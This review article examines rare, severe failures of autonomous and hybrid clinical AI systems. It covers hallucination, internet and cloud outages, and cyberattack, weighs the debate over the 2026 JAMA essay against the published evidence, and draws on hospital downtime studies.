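# Tail risks of autonomous and human-AI hybrid clinical systems: internet loss, cyberattack and hallucination

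## Autonomous and hybrid clinical AI, and what makes a risk a tail risk

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs part of the clinical reasoning in a patient's care, such as taking a history, proposing a diagnosis, choosing a test or writing a prescription. In a March 2026 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), 81% of doctors said they used AI in their work, and the number who do so has doubled since 2023 (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview for the trade magazine Chief Healthcare Executive). Much of this use is clerical, such as writing notes of conversations and discharge papers, but a few systems act on a patient's care without a clinician approving the step. All of these systems can fail in rare and very harmful ways when the internet connection drops, an attacker gets into the system, or the AI produces a fluent but false statement. It is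 still unclear whether involving a clinician makes such failures less harmful, and the question has been hotly debated since August 2026.

### Who approves the output

Most of the systems in this debate rest on a large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* explains that an LLM processes trillions of words in training and picks up the statistical patterns of language. It uses those patterns to produce an answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. A newer type, the reasoning model, works through a problem in steps and checks its own work along the way. The basic procedure does not compare the finished sentence with the facts. Likely sentences about medicine are usually true, but some are false or unsupported by the record the model was given. When such a sentence is fluent, people call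 it a hallucination.

An autonomous clinical system is an AI whose output affects a patient's care without a clinician approving it first. In a hybrid clinical system, an AI and a clinician both contribute, and the clinician makes the decision, reviews the AI's output or can overrule it. A human "in the loop" approves each output before anything happens to the patient, while a human "on the loop" watches the system run and can intervene.

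OpenEvidence, a program that searches the medical literature and answers doctors' questions, is at the hybrid end, with the clinician in the loop. WBUR's *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI* (2025) describes one use of it. Raja-Elie Abdulnour, an intensive-care physician in Boston, had a patient on a ventilator whose test pointed to streptococcal pneumonia, and the team was ready to switch to a narrow antibiotic aimed at that bacterium. Abdulnour had doubts because he remembered the same patient having the same result a few months earlier, when treatment for streptococcus had not helped. He asked OpenEvidence whether the test could be picking up the old infection. The program answered that it could, and cited sources. He read the whole answer, looked at the references and kept the patient on broad antibiotics. The patient came off the ventilator, and later tests confirmed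 the answer.

Fortune (2026) reports that an autonomous AI system in Utah prescribes medicine without a physician in the loop, and that physicians have warned of the risk to patients. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) singles out Doctronic's Utah programme as the one to watch. At Curai Health, an online clinic that is only partly autonomous, AI does much of the work with patients, while a medical team handles prescriptions and complicated cases, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*.

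A human "on the loop" makes a system hybrid only if the human can still stop the output in time. A 2026 JAMA paper by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel defines autonomous clinical AI as systems that make care determinations "without clinician review of each case", as quoted in Hurroz's *Six Reasons We Are Not Ready for Autonomous AI Doctors*. A model bill for US state legislatures, described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), also uses supervision of each individual case as the test. By that standard, a service whose doctors read a sample of charts every Friday is autonomous. This is reasonable, because the Friday reading cannot help a patient who took the wrong drug on Tuesday.

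### Rare, severe and shared

A tail risk is the risk of an event that is rare but severe, so it hardly changes the average outcome and may never appear in an ordinary trial. The name comes from the thin end of a probability curve, where the extreme outcomes lie. In clinical AI, the event can also affect many patients at once, which matters as much as its rarity and severity. Engineers call the mechanism a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes many parts, sites or patients' care fail together.

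Abdulnour's case illustrates the difference. Tests of the kind he used come out falsely positive in about 3% to 4% of patients. If he had trusted this one, a single patient in a single Boston unit would have received the wrong antibiotic, and a colleague on the next shift might have noticed. If hospitals everywhere let the same AI choose the antibiotic, and its maker one morning released an update that treated every positive test as proof of a current infection, every patient with a false positive that day would get the wrong drug. Colleagues would not provide an independent check, because the same model would be choosing for their patients too.

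Some invented round figures show why an average hides this. Let 10,000 physicians each see 20 patients a day, and let each physician make a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, independently of the others. That makes 200 serious mistakes a day among 200,000 patients, and chance alone rarely moves the daily count outside the range from 160 to 240. Now let one AI model see the same patients and make half as many mistakes, 100 a day. On one day in 2,000, however, a faulty update makes it seriously wrong for one patient in 20, which is 10,000 people. Over the 2,000 days its average is

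(1,999 × 100 + 1 × 10,000) / 2,000 ≈ 105 mistakes a day.

The bad day raises the AI's average by five mistakes a day. By this measure, the AI is still almost twice as safe as the physicians. But about once every five and a half years, it does as much damage in one day as the physicians do in fifty, and it does so everywhere at once, leaving no unaffected hospital to send patients to. A 60-day trial would have about a 97% chance of missing the bad day, in which case it would report 100 mistakes a day.

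Physicians learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines, so their errors are not independent, and a bad habit can spread through the whole profession. But this takes years, and the habit shows up in surveys of ordinary practice, so researchers can detect its effect on average performance. A software update can spread an error to every site that uses the system within hours.

Internet loss and cyberattack fit the definition because many LLM products run in a distant data centre, so a lost connection or an attack on the provider can make the AI unavailable to every clinic that uses it. A single hallucination usually harms one patient at most, but hallucination becomes a shared failure when a model repeats the same false statement wherever the same kind of case comes up.

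### The argument for taking the physician out

The prevailing view in medicine has been that AI should support physicians. Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in his book *A Giant Leap* that the best care will come from physicians with AI, and that care by AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". In August 2026 JAMA, the American Medical Association's journal, published an opinion essay that reversed this ranking, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* It is by Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and health policy scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, his research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, and Khosla's son Neal. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) dates the essay to 14 August, while the medical information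 service epocrates dates it to 17 August.

Three of the four have a financial interest in the subject. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health. Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and was an early backer of OpenAI. *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion piece in The Medical Republic, points out that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, a growth equity firm with healthcare holdings. These interests are a reason to read the evidence closely, but they do not settle whether it is right. They also do not all favor the JAMA essay's prediction that AI alone will overtake doctors supervising AI assistants. A later Khosla essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, describes the family's start-up as using that supervised arrangement.

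On the authors' reading of the studies since January 2024, LLMs already rival or outperform physicians at five cognitive tasks: eliciting the relevant information from the patient, establishing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen, because the models keep improving while physicians who rely on them lose practice.

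The argument so far is compatible with Wachter's top tier of physicians with AI. The authors exclude that tier because of evidence on how humans and AI perform together. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, adding a human to an AI helped when the human was better at the task and hurt when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found a similar result. The authors suggest algorithm aversion as a partial explanation. People tend to distrust and override an algorithm even after hearing that it is more accurate, and this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. The authors conclude that superior autonomous AI will likely be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

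Emanuel gave Southwick the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. Such an AI makes one mistake in 1,000 cases, so a reviewing doctor can improve at most one case but has 999 chances to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. If she does that twice, the pair makes more mistakes than the AI alone, even if she corrects the AI's one mistake. Review can help when the AI is right only 90% of the time. That AI makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and a doctor who corrects 30 of them while spoiling 9 correct answers reduces the total to 79.

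The reasoning is sound within limits, but it treats all mistakes as equally bad and assumes that the 99.9% holds every day. On the day of the faulty update described above, the AI is wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000, so a reviewer has many more errors to catch. Wachter doubts that she would catch them, a concern he credits to Michelle Mello, a Stanford scholar of health law. Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) recounts the scenario, in which a physician learns to trust an AI that has been right the last 20 times, then it goes badly wrong and the physician gets sued. Reviewers also get very little practice at finding mistakes when an AI is accurate enough to make review look wasteful.

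### The replies

The cardiologist Eric Topol, who writes on medical AI, objected on X that the studies behind the essay were not done in real-world medicine, so its claim "remains unproven". Emanuel partly agrees. He told Southwick that only a few of the studies took place in real clinical situations, and he blamed the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment for holding up the rest. A text on Vinay Prasad's website explains that the setting matters because an expert has assembled, checked and edited the facts in a test case before the model receives them, which removes the gaps and errors of a real record. The essay's comparison with chess, where computers playing alone had overtaken the best human-computer teams by 2017, has the same weakness because the information in a chess position is already complete and correct.

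Even good results from real clinics might not show that a system helps patients. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* draws on decades of hospital quality improvement to warn that improving a measurable step in care does not necessarily improve patients' outcomes. In a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care, an LLM-based aid improved written diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change the rate of treatment failure.

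The AMA responded the same week with a framework, written with the Digital Medicine Society, that keeps physicians responsible for human connection, clinical judgment and stewardship of technology. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens that physicians "have to be in the loop", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. His other objections are stronger than this appeal to intuition. TecnoAndroid reports him saying that many of the studies were unblinded simulations and that some do not support the thesis. Research published in February 2026 also suggests that most patients cannot communicate well enough with an LLM to get the information it could provide. Emanuel replied that the forecast covers the next four years, and that ChatGPT is less than four years old.

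Wachter's reply, "On Straw Men and Doormen", conceded more than the AMA did. He accepts that an AI given a curated set of facts will often beat doctors at diagnosis and management, and that doctors who intervene may sometimes hinder it. But he doubts that the AI will receive curated facts, because patients usually do not know which parts of their story matter. He cites an Oxford study in which an AI did substantially worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case than when it received a written clinical summary. Wachter uses the doormen to represent everything else a physician does, such as telling a patient about a grave prognosis. People once expected automatic doors to abolish the doorman, but he also took in parcels, fed pets and listened to complaints, and luxury buildings still employ him.

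*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes the full text of Emanuel and Baker-Butler's reply. They argue that the laypeople in the Oxford study were describing somebody else's illness. One participant, told of the worst headache of a person's life, typed that it was a "bad headache", which someone in that much pain would be unlikely to do. This is a fair criticism of the study's design, but it does not show that frightened or confused patients report their own symptoms well. Their better evidence is a study of 461 real patient visits, in which an AI questioned patients online and made better treatment recommendations than the physicians, who had access to the AI's recommendations. That weakens Topol's objection considerably. It does not answer Ranji's, because the quality of recommendations is still a measure of process.

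The authors think that keeping physicians in the loop will kill patients. They estimate that about 12 million diagnoses a year are wrong, and they note that between 15% and 35% of older people living outside institutions receive drugs that geriatricians list as inappropriate for their age. They also compare hybrid care to cars with automatic safety features but human drivers, which by an estimate they cite kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. This everyday harm is large and steady, and an AI that reduced it would save many lives, but none of these figures measures what happens when one fault affects a whole fleet of cars or a whole country's clinics.

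Wachter now agrees that AI will learn to form an accurate picture of a messy real case. They still disagree about how much of medicine lies outside diagnosis and treatment choice, and how long patients will keep valuing that part.

Rare failures get little attention in this exchange. The closest caveat that Medical Economics lists from the JAMA essay is that LLMs remain unpredictable in some circumstances under adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke mistakes. Emanuel went further in his interview. He conceded, in Southwick's paraphrase, that health systems will need skilled doctors who do not rely solely on AI if a power outage or a cyberattack knocks a hospital's computers offline. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case because, according to the essay, physicians will lose skill as they come to depend on AI, and those same physicians will be on duty during the outage.

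## What AI alone gains in average accuracy

The risk of rare disasters from an autonomous system would be worth accepting only if the system performed better than the alternative in routine use. Measuring that gain requires comparing AI alone with both clinicians working alone and clinicians using AI. Few studies make both comparisons, and even fewer involve patients whose care depended on the answer.

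### Humans and AI as a team

The JAMA essay relies on two reviews for its claim that a human can worsen a good AI's performance. The larger review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The review reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If that spread is 10 points, a g of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

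On average, the human-AI teams scored 0.23 lower than whichever member did better alone, although they scored 0.64 higher than humans alone. The teams scored 0.46 higher than the humans when humans outperformed the AI, but 0.54 lower than the AI when it outperformed humans.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who tested two tasks with the same screen, the same participant pool and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, so the AI did better by itself. At classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. A likely reason for the difference is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore the AI.

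The review's tasks involving hotel reviews and birds differ greatly from clinical work, and Medical Economics counts 20 or more medical experiments among the 106. In over 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments gave the human and the AI separate parts of the job, and the small gain they showed could be chance. The finding therefore applies to a clinician who reviews an AI's answer, and is weak evidence about a clinic where the AI takes the history and the clinician examines the patient.

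Most of the AI in that review was also older and non-generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. The 420 papers barely overlap with the earlier set but show the same pattern. Teams beat humans alone by 0.53 and fell 0.35 short of the better of the human or the AI alone. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, so individual numbers may be wrong. Teams that divided the work did better this time, but the researchers treat that as a hypothesis to test.

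Some of the loss may come from the design of the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the 2024 review, found that most of them left out features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether they had been right. Humans and AI worked somewhat better together in studies that gave this feedback, and in those that also provided explanations from the AI, the teams outperformed both the human and the AI alone. The evidence is tentative because feedback was not randomised across the studies.

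The second review, by Liu and colleagues (2025), is closer to the question because its 52 studies all come from clinical settings. According to the abstract in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, AI improved clinicians' performance, but the pair rarely outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Clinicians gained more when they looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they made up their minds first, and juniors gained more than seniors. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) reports that the JAMA essay cites the review as finding that physician-AI teams did not outperform AI alone. That finding does not show that adding a physician is likely to make the AI's results worse, as the essay claims, and for that claim the essay relies on the general meta-analysis.

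Individual studies have produced conflicting results. In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, recounted in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, an AI beat 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy. Seeing its output did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight. By contrast, UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a clinician and one LLM together diagnosing more accurately than either did alone. The JAMA forecast excludes radiology, epocrates notes, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians in that field.

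### Written cases

The best-known result comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, this trial randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work through up to six written cases in an hour, either with GPT-4 or with only their usual reference sources. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps. The physicians with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% and, after adjustment, was 16 percentage points ahead of the physicians without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

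The interval is wide because the AI's result is based on three runs through the same six cases. The researchers had also refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several rounds, whereas five of the 25 physicians assigned to use it had never tried it before. The 92% is a score for written reasoning, not the share of patients GPT-4 diagnosed correctly. The cases, which epocrates calls "real patient cases", came from actual patients, but the researchers then edited them, for instance by replacing the name of a telltale rash with a description of it.

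*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 commentary in Nature Medicine, includes a table of eight comparative studies. Two of the other studies also tested all three arrangements on written cases. In one, another Goh trial, physicians decided how to manage patients. In the other, McDuff and colleagues measured how often the correct diagnosis appeared among the first ten suggestions.

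| Trial | Cases and physicians | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis, 2024 | 6 cases, 50 physicians | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, management, 2025 | 5 cases, 92 physicians | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, diagnosis, 2025 | 302 cases, 20 physicians | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

AI alone scored highest in each comparison, but its lead over physicians with AI ranged from 16 points to less than one. In the management trial, physicians who used GPT-4 did almost as well as GPT-4 alone.

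Models newer than GPT-4 have widened the gap on cases like these. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave five management cases from an earlier trial to o1-preview, a reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored a median of 86%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 and 41% for physicians using GPT-4. Results from physicians using a model three years out of date are a poor guide to what hybrids can do now, but Brodeur and colleagues did not test physicians working with o1-preview.

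### Real records and real visits

The 461 real online visits that Emanuel and Baker-Butler cited against Wachter come from a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of an AI system used at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group. Physicians Practice reports that the AI's treatment recommendations were optimal in 77.1% of cases and the physicians' in 67.1%, a difference of about 46 visits. The physicians could see the AI's recommendations, so the study compares AI alone with a human-AI hybrid, which is the comparison in dispute.

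Brodeur and colleagues also tested an LLM, o1, on the charts of real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They gave it the chart text available at three moments: triage, the first assessment by an emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. Two attending physicians listed their diagnoses for the same cases, and two others graded all the lists without knowing the source. The blinding worked, since both graders answered "can't tell" more than 80% of the time when asked whether a list came from a human or an AI.

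The version published in Science in 2026 covers 76 cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that at triage the AI gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 51 cases (67.1%), compared with 42 (55.3%) for the human comparator. In the preprint, which had 79 cases, the model's lead over the better of the two physicians shrank from about 11 percentage points at triage to about 4 at admission, when the chart held much more information. The model did not affect any patient's care. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency decisions often depend on how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, which a list of diagnoses does not measure.

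MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) comes closer to a full autonomous clinical system. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers et al., 2026) connected it to a sealed-off copy of a hospital record system, where it could question a patient, order tests, read the results, prescribe drugs and arrange surgery or admission. The cases were real emergency visits from MIMIC-IV, a database of past hospital records, but a second language model played the patient, answering only from the history in the chart. Across 574 cases of eight diseases, MIRA reached the recorded diagnosis in 88.9%. It missed two of 148 appendicitis cases but got only 72.4% of pneumonia cases right. Physicians worked through 311 of the cases in the same simulation. On these, MIRA was right in 87.8%, four board-certified physicians in 78.1%, and a mixed group of residents and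 specialists in 71.1%.

Nature published the referees' objections to the first version in the *Peer Review File*. One referee noted that the researchers had removed patients whose diagnosis was ambiguous, and that everyone in the dataset had needed admission, so the test never measured whether MIRA could recognise someone who could go home. Another complained about a medication score on which the AI got 94.6% and the physicians 5.1%. The physicians had written "continue home meds", as doctors do, and the scoring counted that as no match. The first version compared MIRA only with the mixed group. The board-certified group in the published paper answers part of the criticism, but a referee had asked for emergency physicians, and *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists the physicians' fields as internal medicine, radiology and haemato-oncology.

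The AI's lead is similar in all three studies: 10.0 points for treatment recommendations at Cedars-Sinai, 11.8 for diagnosis at triage and 9.7 for MIRA. The studies use different scales, and two have no hybrid arm. Ten more good answers per 100 patients is a reasonable working figure to compare with rare failures, though it is probably generous because MIRA's result came from sorted cases and the charts at triage contained little information.

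### From better answers to better health

Ten better answers produce fewer than ten healthier patients, because many people recover whatever the doctor writes and some do badly despite the right treatment. The trial that Ranji cites against the JAMA essay gives the best idea of how much smaller the gain in health is. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) enrolled 9,691 real patients at 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. It randomised the 103 clinical officers who treated them, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to use the electronic record with or without an LLM that commented on their notes and plans.

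Expert reviewers of 2,000 visits found better notes in the LLM group, where the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high. Treatment failure within 14 days, the main outcome, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the LLM (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the LLM, with five fewer failures per 1,000 patients and a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A modest reduction in failures is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely.

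No clinic in the trial let the AI act alone, so the result does not refute the JAMA paper, and part of it supports the paper's argument. The expert panel examined 1,000 cases in which the LLM had raised its most serious alert, and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. The clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 of these cases, and the panel considered their decisions unjustified in 716. An AI allowed to act alone might have done better for many of those patients, but it would also have acted on the 42 pieces of advice that the panel rated somewhat or clearly unsafe.

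Another doubt concerns the information patients give the AI. As Emanuel and Baker-Butler object, the laypeople in the 2026 Oxford study that Wachter cites were acting out somebody else's illness. This could well have exaggerated the AI's trouble with lay descriptions. It could also have hidden some of that trouble, because participants had the relevant facts in a script, while real patients have to work out which symptoms are worth mentioning. Only a study of people describing their own symptoms can separate the two effects.

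One such study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), tested AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system. In it, 100 patients of a Boston primary care clinic typed out their complaint to AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. A physician watched each chat live over a video link, with instructions to interrupt if a patient seemed in danger or very upset, and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards. None of the seven physicians who took turns had to stop a chat. The final diagnosis, which the researchers looked up eight weeks later, was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its first three suggestions in 75%.

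These figures are evidence against the most pessimistic interpretation of the Oxford result, because ordinary patients can evidently give an LLM enough information to be useful. But these patients were a favourable group. All had English as their main language, used the clinic's online portal and had a laptop or similar device. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints.

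AMIE showed no clear lead over the clinicians either. Blinded evaluators rated its lists of diagnoses and the safety of its plans about the same as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had received the transcript of AMIE's chat, which may have influenced their lists, and they had also seen the patient, which AMIE had not. The study had no group of patients who skipped the chat, so it cannot show whether the chat improved care.

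### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

All of these percentages give every mistake the same weight. Suppose two systems each assess 1,000 people with a headache and each get 950 right. In all 50 of its errors, the first system mistakes a migraine for a tension headache, which causes the patients some unnecessary pain. The second makes that same error 45 times and sends five people with bleeding in the brain home with a painkiller. Both are 95% accurate, so a trial that compares accuracy would rank them equal.

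Brodeur and colleagues counted "cannot-miss" diagnoses separately in a set of 18 teaching cases. These are conditions that a clinician has to consider at once because overlooking them can be disastrous. In the typical case, o1-preview listed 92% of them, which was not significantly better than attending physicians, residents or the older GPT-4. On the same teaching cases, the model's written reasoning earned a perfect score 78 times out of 80, against 28 out of 80 for attending physicians. The model scored much higher on reasoning but did not clearly miss fewer of the most dangerous diagnoses, though the study may have had too few cases to detect a real difference. Similarly, *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that models' scores for avoiding harm on a benchmark called NOHARM correlated only moderately with their scores on tests of medical knowledge.

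The averages also describe systems that were running and not under attack. Ferber and colleagues ran 880 hostile prompts to see whether the simulated patient would reveal the diagnosis, but they did not direct these prompts at MIRA. In Kenya, where the LLM was built into a cloud-based record, the trial report mentions a configuration error that temporarily gave the AI to some clinicians who were supposed to work without it. Nobody tested what happens when clinicians or patients who rely on the AI suddenly lose access to it.

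## Losing the internet, the cloud or the model

Hospitals have lost their computer systems many times, and a few research teams have measured what followed. Nearly all of this evidence concerns record systems and email, but it is relevant to clinical AI because an LLM service needs the same networks and records and adds further dependencies.

### The path of one request

Suppose a nurse is about to give an antibiotic to a patient with failing kidneys and uses a tablet computer at the bedside to ask an AI for the dose. The tablet sends the question over the hospital network and through the internet link to a cloud host, a rented data centre where the AI vendor's application runs. The application fetches the patient's weight, allergies and latest kidney test from the record system. It adds these to the question and sends the text to the model provider, the company that runs the LLM. The answer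 then travels back to the tablet.

A fault at any point can stop the system from answering, which the nurse will notice. It can also cause the system to give an answer that looks normal but is based on outdated or incomplete information.

| Where the fault is | Visible stop | Silent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside tablet | The screen freezes | The app shows an answer saved yesterday |
| Hospital network | The app reports no connection | A new blood result reaches the record an hour late |
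| Internet link | The request times out | The last lines of the answer are missing |
| Cloud host | The app does not open | The app uses an old copy of the record |
| Record system | The record does not load | The record loads without its allergy list |
| Model provider | An error message appears | A faulty or different model gives a worse answer |

When the system visibly stops, the nurse can phone a pharmacist or look up the dose, and the patient gets the drug a little late. A silent fault is more dangerous. If the app uses Monday's kidney test and the kidneys failed on Tuesday, the AI may recommend a dose that was right on Monday but is now toxic. A very long record can cause a similar problem, because the app may cut the text to fit the model's input limit and lose an allergy noted years ago.

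Silent faults also occur at the companies that run the models. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. In 14.5% of the high-severity incidents they analysed, the service returned an invalid answer without any error message. Most of these incidents involved poor-quality output. The rest came from faulty content filters, which let harmful text through or blocked legitimate requests. Faulty processors can also turn answers into gibberish, which a nurse would spot more easily than a plausible dose that is double the correct one.

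Automatic monitors missed many of the incidents. Engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services, and the AI incidents took about 70% longer to resolve. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so monitoring has probably improved since. But a provider that relies on users to report bad answers may still miss them in an autonomous clinical system, because the user is often a patient who may not recognise them.

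### Forty-four hours a year

The nurse can replace a broken tablet with another one, but the request still needs five links: the hospital network, the internet link, the cloud host, the record system and the model provider. If each link works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all five work together for

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.5% of the time.

The AI is unavailable for about 44 of the 8,760 hours in a year, although each link is down for less than nine hours.

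Published figures for single hospital systems are in the same range. *Performability Evaluation of Load Balancing and Fail-over Strategies for Medical Information Systems* cites an uptime of 99.85% at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City, or 13 hours of downtime a year. It also cites a busy urban emergency department that lost access to its electronic record 12 times between May 2016 and December 2017, for a total of 58 hours, or about 35 hours a year.

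The danger of downtime depends on how long each outage lasts as well as on the yearly total. Forty-four hours could be 2,640 one-minute interruptions, which would be a nuisance, or a single outage from Friday evening to Sunday afternoon.

The usual remedy is a spare, such as a second internet connection that also works 99.9% of the time. If the two connections fail independently, both are down together for 0.001 × 0.001 of the year, or about 32 seconds. But they may run through the same trench or depend on the same power supply, so one digger or power cut could disable both. If shared causes account for just a tenth of each connection's downtime, the hospital loses both for about 53 minutes a year, a hundred times longer than if the failures were independent. Even a perfect spare would not reduce the downtime of the other four links in the chain, which totals 35 hours a year.

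Two cloud failures in 2025 had shared causes of this kind. On 20 October, a fault in the automatic system that manages internet addresses for an Amazon database service made the service unreachable in Amazon's Virginia region, and many apps that depended on it stopped working. On 18 November, an oversized configuration file crashed servers across the network of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for other companies' websites. The ChatGPT and Claude websites both had trouble, so a clinic that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both.

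### What accidental outages did to hospitals

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Technicians had to repair each machine by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning American hospital networks from the outside to detect ransomware, so they could measure the effect. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%). Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including fetal monitoring, medical images and patient records. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but 43 were down for more than two days.

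The scans covered only hospitals that use Epic, a widely used record system, and could not show what happened to patients. The best evidence of what happens to patients comes from smaller outages that researchers could observe from the inside.

In November 2017, three Swedish emergency departments lost their shared record system for 96 hours. Staff had expected 44 hours of downtime for an update, but the servers were too small for the new version. Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms were already studying workload there, and they describe the outage in *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* (2019). The record system normally gave staff an overview of every patient in the department, and each hospital replaced that overview in a different way.

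| Hospital | Replacement for the patient overview | Median stay, normal | Median stay, downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linköping | Digital list on a local network | 3 h 56 min | 4 h 15 min |
| Motala | Whiteboard | 2 h 47 min | 2 h 51 min |
| Norrköping | None | 3 h 34 min | 4 h 50 min |

At Norrköping, the number of patients per bed also more than doubled, from 0.71 to 1.59. The comparison suggests that even a whiteboard helps but does not prove it, because Motala's department was small enough for staff to see most of it at a glance and Linköping added a complete extra team. Delays were shorter at these two hospitals, but the share of staff ratings that indicated a high workload also rose at both, from 22.9% to 41% at Motala.

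*Clinical impact of intraoperative electronic health record downtime on surgical patients* (Harrison, Siwani and Pickering, 2019) covered six years of surgery at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. It compared patients whose care overlapped with more than an hour of downtime with patients whose care did not. According to *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*, a review that quotes the results, the exposed patients spent 10% longer in the operating room and 4% longer in hospital afterwards. Harrison and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths within 30 days. Downtime may not have caused all of the extra operating time, since longer operations are more likely to overlap with an outage. The result on deaths is reassuring about ordinary outages, but an average over many outages could hide serious harm from a single one.

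Hospitals' own incident reports can miss harm too. In 2016, an English hospital lost its electronic pathology system for three weeks because of a failure at the neighbouring hospital that ran its laboratory service. The hospital reviewed its incident reports and concluded that the outage had harmed nobody. But Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 staff for *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, and a consultant pathologist described a patient who received unnecessary treatment after the usual electronic checks on samples lapsed. Junior doctors recalled patients on intravenous fluids because of their kidney results. Without earlier results, the doctors could not tell whether these values were new or normal for that patient. An LLM that received only the latest result would have had the same difficulty.

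The lapsed sample checks are typical of downtime. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology* explains that staff make more errors when they copy information by hand, while the electronic checks that would catch those errors are off. Errors can also occur after the outage, when someone enters the paper notes into the restored record.

Paper records were sometimes unavailable too. In *No paper, but the same routines*, a study of two Norwegian hospitals, a senior doctor estimated that 10–20% of the information used to be missing at night, when staff searched for paper records. With electronic records, he put the figure at a percent or two. But a computer failure can affect everyone in the hospital at once, rather than just the one patient whose folder is lost.

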